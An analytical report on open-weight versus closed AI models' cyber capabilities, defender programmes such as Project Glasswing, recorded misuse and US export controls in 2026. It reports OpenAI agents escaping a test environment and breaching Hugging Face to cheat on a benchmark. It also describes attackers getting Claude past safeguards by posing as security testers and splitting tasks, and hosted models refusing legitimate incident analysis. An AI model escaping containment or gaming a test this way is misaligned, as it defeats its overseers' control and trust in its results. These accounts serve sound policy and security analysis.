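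Researchers disagree about how far behind GLM-5.3 is. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier. In Anthropic's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American models, The Straits Times reports. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months, using a cyber index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

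These estimates disagree more than the difference in months suggests. A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 at the level of roughly February 2026, where AISI's short tasks had already placed GLM-5.2. Anthropic's comparison puts GLM-5.3 close to a model from April that was far ahead of anything available in February. Anthropic's tests concentrated on building exploits, where Z.ai reported its largest gains, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up in that skill before others. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

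The closed models have also improved. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on this range, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run.

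Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. He bases this on a lag of four to six months, which assumes that open developers will keep catching up at the recent pace. Zero Energy was easier to attack than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network directly, and that no security staff were there to respond.

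### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI also measures the lag in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's general index. The average gap was eight points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated a lag of three months. More recently, the programmer and writer Sebastian Raschka found a similar lag. His *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind.

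CAISI's estimate for an earlier model was much longer. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

| Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | nearly 7 months | AISI |
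| GLM-5.2 | Cyber, several tests | about 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Leading open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |

An open-weight model can trail further in cyber capability than in general ability, or the reverse. K3 came close to the best American models in general ability but was far behind them in hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cyber capability, but in general ability it only matched one from December 2025.

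The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests, and public tests may make it look too short. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself, and which was therefore unlikely to be in anyone's training data.

CAISI combines results from different tests with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model has a 50 per cent chance, the stronger one has about 91 per cent. The method can compare models that took different tests, but K3's overall cyber score is much less certain than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone.

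Researchers also calculate the lag differently. Epoch averages it over a period in which several open models led in turn, while AISI matches a particular open model to an older closed one. The average lag can therefore be short even if an open equivalent of an unusually strong closed model takes a long time to appear. Defenders preparing for a particular capability need to know how long that will take, but they can learn it only after the open model appears.

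### Whether attackers can use the model

Advertised prices are for hosted models, but an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring needs enough hardware to run the model. K3 needs at least eight powerful chips. An attacker could instead use cloud machines, as CAISI did to test GLM-5.2. A criminal group with money could do this, but a teenager with a gaming computer could not.

Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about a Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that the model combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from security researchers, who presumably knew which flaws to choose and could tell whether the exploit worked. A novice might have spent far longer or failed.

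Testers rarely measure this difference. AISI's ranges show what a model can do alone after being given access to a network, and AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test would help a human attacker. None of these published cyber tests compares novices working with and without a model, as the biology trials did.

### Whether defenders can repair flaws in time

The lag may be barely long enough for defenders to fix the vulnerabilities they find. Landolt and colleagues estimate that a patch takes ten weeks to ship and another nine to install. The total, roughly four and a half months, is slightly longer than the shortest estimates of the lag. At Commey's illustrative rate for deploying protection, defenders would have about a 57 per cent chance of finishing within four months and a 77 per cent chance within seven.

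Selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and cites a newspaper report that emergency responders were under strain in October. Lambert thinks the strain may be a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing software. But it also suggests that the number of people available to make repairs now limits how much gets repaired.

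Attackers can also find a flaw by studying its fix, and Firefox's developers publish fixes before the updates containing them reach users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Even if open-weight models had trailed further behind, this gap would have remained, because the published fix had already revealed the flaw. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days.

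### Low prices for attackers and defenders

Low prices make it practical to attack many targets. At AISI's prices, 10,000 runs on a simulated network would cost $850,000 with Opus 4.6 and $11,900 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker looking for any weak company can afford many failed runs with the cheaper model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers raised similar concerns about GLM-5.2, which cost about half as much to run as leading closed models.

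Later tests by the evaluation company Vals found an even larger difference in price. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives in two simulated networks, compared with 81 per cent for a restricted OpenAI model. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model. OpenAI's model still had a clear advantage in complex attacks, achieving 27 of 31 objectives in the harder network, compared with 21 for DeepSeek.

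Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks low prices also help companies test and protect their own systems. His argument is most convincing for defenders who have to run many tests, such as volunteers checking thousands of free programs. A hospital that wants to test its network once would save little by paying $1.19 instead of $85, because it spends far more on the staff who act on the results. Low prices therefore help poorly funded defenders mainly when they can also fix the flaws they find. A volunteer who does this for a widely used program may protect thousands of organisations. Finding more flaws may not help a hospital that cannot update its equipment.

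## Field reports: who has used open and restricted models, and for what

AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, so tests on them don't measure how much a model helps people investigate a break-in. The model-sharing company Hugging Face got a real test of this in July 2026, when it had to sort through a log of more than 17,000 events left by an intruder who had spent a weekend in its systems.

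### How Hugging Face investigated the break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset. Two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. From there the attacker collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a language model it already used to pick out real warnings from its daily security alerts.

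The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the order of events from the log, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the hosted models were also slower and more expensive, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

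Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in AISI's cyber tests, but it was good enough to read logs. For this kind of work, a defender may gain more from a model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. This supports having some capable open-weight models available, but it is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable ones.

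### Whose model attacked

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". The technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik argues in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* that rules restricting legitimate defenders put them at a disadvantage while attackers still have capable models.

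When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or had tricked a hosted one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacking agents were its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* explains that OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure the most they could do. The agents escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production database, which held the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and treated the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

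The attack did not depend on whether anyone had published weights. One of the models OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available only as a hosted model, and the other was unreleased. The attack also did not show that safeguards on hosted models fail, because OpenAI had turned its safeguards down for the test. OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails it uses for customers would have detected the activity as unsafe.

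The case shows that a provider's refusals can obstruct a legitimate defender in an emergency, and that the defender can use an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Vetting customers would be another remedy. By 21 July OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but Hugging Face had already finished its first analysis with GLM-5.2.

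Hugging Face advises other companies to have a suitable model running on their own hardware before they need it. This is easy for a company with many machine-learning engineers. A reader of the disclosure asked what smaller organisations should do, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. If that is right, the hardware is affordable, but a small firm would still need someone to set up the model and judge its results.

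### Who was admitted to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest documented trial of giving defenders access to a model first. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that selected organisations, but not the public, would get Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. The roughly 50 partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

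These organisations are among the best-equipped in the world, unlike the dispersed defenders in Commey's model. The argument for choosing them is that they maintain software other people depend on. A repair to Windows or Chrome also protects a hospital outside Glasswing, if the hospital installs it.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimates there that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Anthropic did not publish a full list of the new members, according to HaystackID, so outsiders cannot check which kinds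 of defender are missing.

The selection of partners also raised the question of what they could tell everyone else. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). A partner that finds a flaw in a shared component but cannot discuss it would protect itself and leave other users exposed.

### How many flaws were found, and how many repaired

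Anthropic and its partners had found their first 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, and that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

The later totals are much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws found, whether or not they were repaired. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. For comparison, the public CVE catalogue of known flaws gained about 93,000 entries in 2026 up to early November. Many of the partners' flaws may be in private code and never get a CVE number, so nobody outside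 can verify the total.

The best record of repairs covers a different part of the project, in which Anthropic scans open-source software itself and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. It publishes the results on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
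|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. If Anthropic had stopped reporting in November, maintainers working at that pace would have needed nearly four years to patch the rest.

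In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still within the 90 days that its policy normally allows before it publishes a flaw, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, because by 2 November they had all been reported more than five months earlier. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, maintainers would have patched only 39 per cent of them. The real share is presumably lower, since some patches may have been for the 3,491 flaws reported later, unless Anthropic has missed many patches.

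Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That is consistent with the backlog because the average includes only flaws that have been patched. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. The other 455 will raise the average if they are fixed.

These results are much worse than expected in theory. Based on Landolt and colleagues' ten-week estimate, most of the May reports should have led to patches by November. But they modelled a defender who works continuously on a few flaws. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer with another job and thirty reports waiting. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

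Companies that repair their own code are quicker. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, which the company credits to AI-driven bug hunting. It also reports that Microsoft had shipped over 5,100 fixes for the year by November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner, but the totals do not separate out the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

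A patch also has to reach users, and the figures don't show whether it does. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, but Anthropic warns that people may not have installed it. Mosk encountered the same gap in the data when studying firms with early access. Administrators have to test and install each additional fix, so a hospital could benefit much less than Microsoft's count suggests.

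### Disputes over the numbers

Security researchers have criticised Glasswing from the start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. Anthropic's response to such complaints is that publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. Both points are reasonable, but withholding the details delays independent checks by months.

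Glasswing's most persistent critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September. Poireault's news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) soon presented the 217 fixes as the project's result after seven months.

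The figure of 217 fixes from Glasswing is too low. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard reports 629 patches. The ledger probably lags behind, since Garrity notes that Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches, and he has traced 442 CVE numbers to Anthropic's work by other means. Neither count includes what partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own products. Even by the dashboard's count, seven out of eight reported open-source flaws have no known patch.

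Garrity's doubts about the quality of reports are better supported. The outside firms that check Anthropic's findings confirmed 94 per cent of those they reviewed. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. These reports came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers. A tester may also confirm that a bug exists when the maintainer, who knows how people use the program, sees no security risk in it. Anthropic counts such cases as true positives.

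People are the bottleneck at each stage. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, which still left more than 28,000 candidates waiting.

Some of those will turn out to be false alarms, but others are real flaws that somebody else may find first. Garrity counts about 1,650 findings now listed as duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September. The OpenSSH team, which makes software for logging in to remote computers, has also noticed that different researchers independently find bugs that AI tools have already identified, so it will release fixes more often.

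This kind of overlap, which Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would help defenders, also makes attackers more likely to find a flaw before it is fixed, because a flaw in the actual backlog can stay open to attack for months after a defender lists it. VulnCheck had warned of this in June.

Garrity knows of only two of the 442 flaws being exploited so far, one in the publishing system Ghost and the other in a file server. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers exploit very few flaws in general. According to Hackaday, only about 200 of the year's roughly 95,000 had reached the American government's list of known exploited flaws. VulnCheck keeps its own list, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but two out of 442 is not unusually low. Many of the details are also still secret.

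Defenders' head start may have ended sooner than Anthropic had planned for. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 ten weeks later. If Anthropic's disputed comparison of the two models is right, the head start lasted about four months, and open-source maintainers had fixed only a small part of the flaws they knew about by the time it ended.

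### Other routes for defenders

OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders access to its models for security work, and The Hacker News (2026) compares it to Anthropic's scheme for verified security professionals. The number of customers admitted would be a poor measure of Daybreak's effect. Comparing it usefully with Glasswing would require tracking the same flaws from discovery to installed patch, and separating companies that repair their own code from volunteers who repair shared code.

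Gold Eagle, by contrast, is a clearinghouse for reports of flaws. It could match duplicate reports before they reach a maintainer and put the most urgent ones first. It would save the time that curl's maintainers spent on weak reports only if it also employed people to check them, and it could not write the patches. Its success should therefore be judged by how soon reported flaws are fixed, not by how many reports it handles.

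Anthropic changed its own scheme in October to offer three levels of access. The lowest level is for defensive work, such as responding to a break-in. The middle level also allows authorised attacks to test systems, and a few verified organisations get the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary customers, 46 at the defensive level and none at the middle level. The tasks were apparently offensive, so the test does not show whether Hugging Face's log would have been blocked at the defensive level.

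### Recorded misuse of hosted models

The refusals that obstructed Hugging Face responded to a real problem, since attackers also claim to be defenders. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, and said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told Claude they worked for a security company and were running legitimate tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

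GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Security researchers complained that it published no technical details that others could use to search their own networks.

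This case counts against the assumption that closing a model keeps it from sophisticated adversaries. A group that could presumably have run an open-weight model chose a hosted one, perhaps because it was better. But closed access also let Anthropic discover and end the campaign.

The suspected biological misuse of Claude that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 is harder to interpret. A provider sees what people ask, but usually not what they do afterwards. The records cannot show whether anyone had the materials or skill to go further, or whether Claude told them anything they could not have found elsewhere. The disclosure is still evidence of interest in misuse, which matters because such attempts have been rare.

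### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program called LAMEHUG, which arrived by email disguised as a message from a government ministry. When someone opened it, the program used Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting documents from the computer. The Ukrainian team linked LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian military intelligence.

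The attackers' program sent requests over the internet to a copy of Qwen hosted by Hugging Face, instead of using a downloaded copy. The program contained the text of those requests, so investigators could see which model it used and what for. If the group had used a private copy to write the same commands beforehand, the Ukrainian team would have found an ordinary malicious program.

A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. The program, which ESET named PromptLock, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a public malware-scanning site while testing it. PromptLock had no victims, but it shows that ransomware can be built around an open-weight model.

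The role of AI in more recent attacks is uncertain. In November 2026, attackers exploited a new flaw in some installations of OpenSSH. One group left behind a program with comments in Chinese that appeared to have been written by AI, according to Hackaday, but nobody named the model. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a campaign that took over 24 firewalls. The investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

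Hacktron, a security company, also tried using AI models to adapt that exploit to new targets. The leading closed models managed it in hours, but the open models it tested did not. If the attackers used AI for this step, a closed model may be more likely, but skilled people could also have done it without AI.

### Why the record is lopsided

Misuse becomes public only if someone notices it, identifies the model and decides to publish. Providers can do all three for their own services. When someone runs downloaded weights on private hardware, the evidence must come from victims, seized equipment or the attacker's mistakes. After Hugging Face was attacked, it had more than 17,000 events to examine but still could not identify the model used.

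Suppose that a hundred criminals use hosted models and another hundred use downloaded ones. If 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second become known, the record will contain 20 cases involving hosted models and one involving a downloaded model. A reader might conclude that hosted models are twenty times as dangerous, although the two groups are the same size. (These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

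The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from a lack of reports. If each serious misuse of a downloaded model has a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, the probability that ten cases all stay hidden is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Finding no reports would then be only weak evidence that there was no serious misuse. If the chance of disclosure is 50 per cent for hosted models, that probability falls to about one in a thousand, so finding no reports would be much stronger evidence.

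Providers do not see everything either. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own computers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI connected its models to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected. Providers also choose what to publish. Anthropic's reports advertise its ability to catch criminals, while other cases might be too embarrassing or sensitive to publish.

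The small number of recorded attacks does not prove that open weights are safe, but opponents of open weights also need evidence for any unrecorded attacks they allege. Defensive use is just as poorly recorded. Hugging Face had good reason to publicise its success with GLM-5.2, because sharing open models is its business, but a hospital that repaired its network with a downloaded model would have no reason to tell anyone.

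## Government controls on weights, hosted access and chips

Providers and victims supply most of the evidence about misuse, but only a government can impose the same restriction on every company in a market. In 2026 the United States used export law to cut off access to two hosted American models, and later to limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies could rent abroad. As of December, it had no rule against publishing model weights.

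### What US export law can reach

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, make or use a product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence based on the item, its destination, who will use it and what for.

A company can export technology without sending anything abroad. If a laboratory in California gives controlled technology to an engineer who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone a model's weights probably counts, since the weights and the model's design together make up the whole working model.

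The regulations generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, for example from a public website. A company that needs a licence to send weights to one colleague abroad might therefore need none to post them publicly. The exclusion protects the free exchange of information, but in 2020 the Commerce Department made an exception that kept certain computer files for making gun parts under control even when someone posts them online. It could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, but this would do little about a Chinese company that publishes its own model from Beijing.

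### The AI Diffusion Rule

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights because it found too little evidence that they added enough risk to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor open weights and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, followed the same approach. It created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives the initial threshold as 10²⁶ computational operations in training. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned companies that rent out computing power to be suspicious if certain foreign customers wanted to train such a model.

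The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open one. This was marginal-risk reasoning, because controlling a model achieves little if foreigners can download a better one. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models under control.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that companies had to judge for themselves how far to comply. The administration drafted a replacement for the chip provisions but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

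In November 2026, BIS issued a new chip rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, which required licenses for closed model weights. BIS acknowledged that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The old rule therefore provides no evidence about whether licensing closed weights would have kept them from anyone.

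### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

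On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular advanced AI model.

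Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models would assist.

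On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones. According to DW, the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

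The reasons for the order remain disputed. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this with it.

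### Whether a chatbot's reply is an export

A Fable 5 user abroad receives answers to questions but never the weights or source code, so Commerce had to argue that access to the model was itself an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this is difficult to reconcile with BIS's earlier positions. In 2016 BIS explained that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. It had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

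Commerce's best argument for treating access to a hosted model as an export may be distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the hosted model's answers, access starts to resemble a transfer of the model. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make access to a hosted model an export either.

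Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested treating individual answers as exports if they contain information needed to make a controlled product. This fits the danger better, because it would cover a recipe for a weapon but not help with a spreadsheet. However, it gives little support to the June order, which covered both models in their entirety.

Legion Legaltech, a legal software company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to rule on whether the order was lawful. The government could therefore impose the same controls again without knowing whether it has the legal power to do so.

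### When a capability justifies control

Hoefer distinguishes two grounds on which the government might have acted. On the incremental view, it should restrict a model only if the model gives adversaries something they cannot get elsewhere. On the capability view, a dangerous capability is enough to justify restricting a model, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence relied on the incremental view, since it argued that other models could do the same things.

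A serious argument for the capability view is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that a model is new and dangerous may come too late. This argument supports restricting weights more strongly than restricting hosted access. Anthropic could tighten Fable 5's safeguards or close accounts after release, and it added a new filter before restoring the model. An open-weight developer could not tighten safeguards or cut off access on copies that people had already downloaded.

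Hoefer also suspects that agencies will gradually adopt the capability view because it is easier to apply. An official can test one model for hacking skill, but judging how much it adds requires current knowledge of every alternative, including foreign ones. CAISI could supply some of that knowledge, but the government has not published a standard for which test results would lead to which restrictions.

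### What the shutdown did to attackers and defenders

The shutdown would have stopped anyone who was using Fable 5 to attack, but it withheld little of the capability described in the Amazon report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had every reason to want the models restored. If the results are right, an attacker could have done this particular task just as well with Kimi K2.7.

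The order would make more sense if a China-linked group had access to Mythos 5, because no open-weight model was nearly as capable at the time. Even then, the government could have asked Anthropic to find out how the group got access and block it before cutting off every legitimate user.

Defenders lost more, at least in theory, because Mythos 5 was available only to organisations that were looking for flaws to fix. Some American partners regained access after two weeks, but the rest, including all the foreign ones, waited longer. They could still use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover.

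Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs this delayed. The number is probably small for open-source software, because maintainers were already receiving reports several times faster than they could patch the flaws and would still have had plenty to fix during a few weeks without new discoveries. Companies that repair their own code quickly may have had more repairs delayed.

The new June filter could have a longer effect. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable was among the hosted models that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack log in July. Nobody has shown that the filter caused those refusals, but blocking more harmless requests makes such failures more likely.

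The shutdown also gave foreign defenders a reason to distrust hosted American models. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned about building on American AI if the United States could switch it off overnight, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. At about the same time, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no government could switch off. The order was meant to keep a capability from foreign adversaries, but it may have increased demand for models that those adversaries can also use freely.

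### Limits on rented chips

Chip controls make it harder to train a model in the first place. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that existing US rules require a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026). But a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips from someone else's data centre in, say, Malaysia.

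BIS moved to close this gap on 16 November. Its new rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The limit also applies to chips already in place. A data centre that later starts serving such a customer above the limit needs permission, and one already doing so has 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that if a data centre cannot identify its customers, the supplier must resolve the doubt before selling to it.

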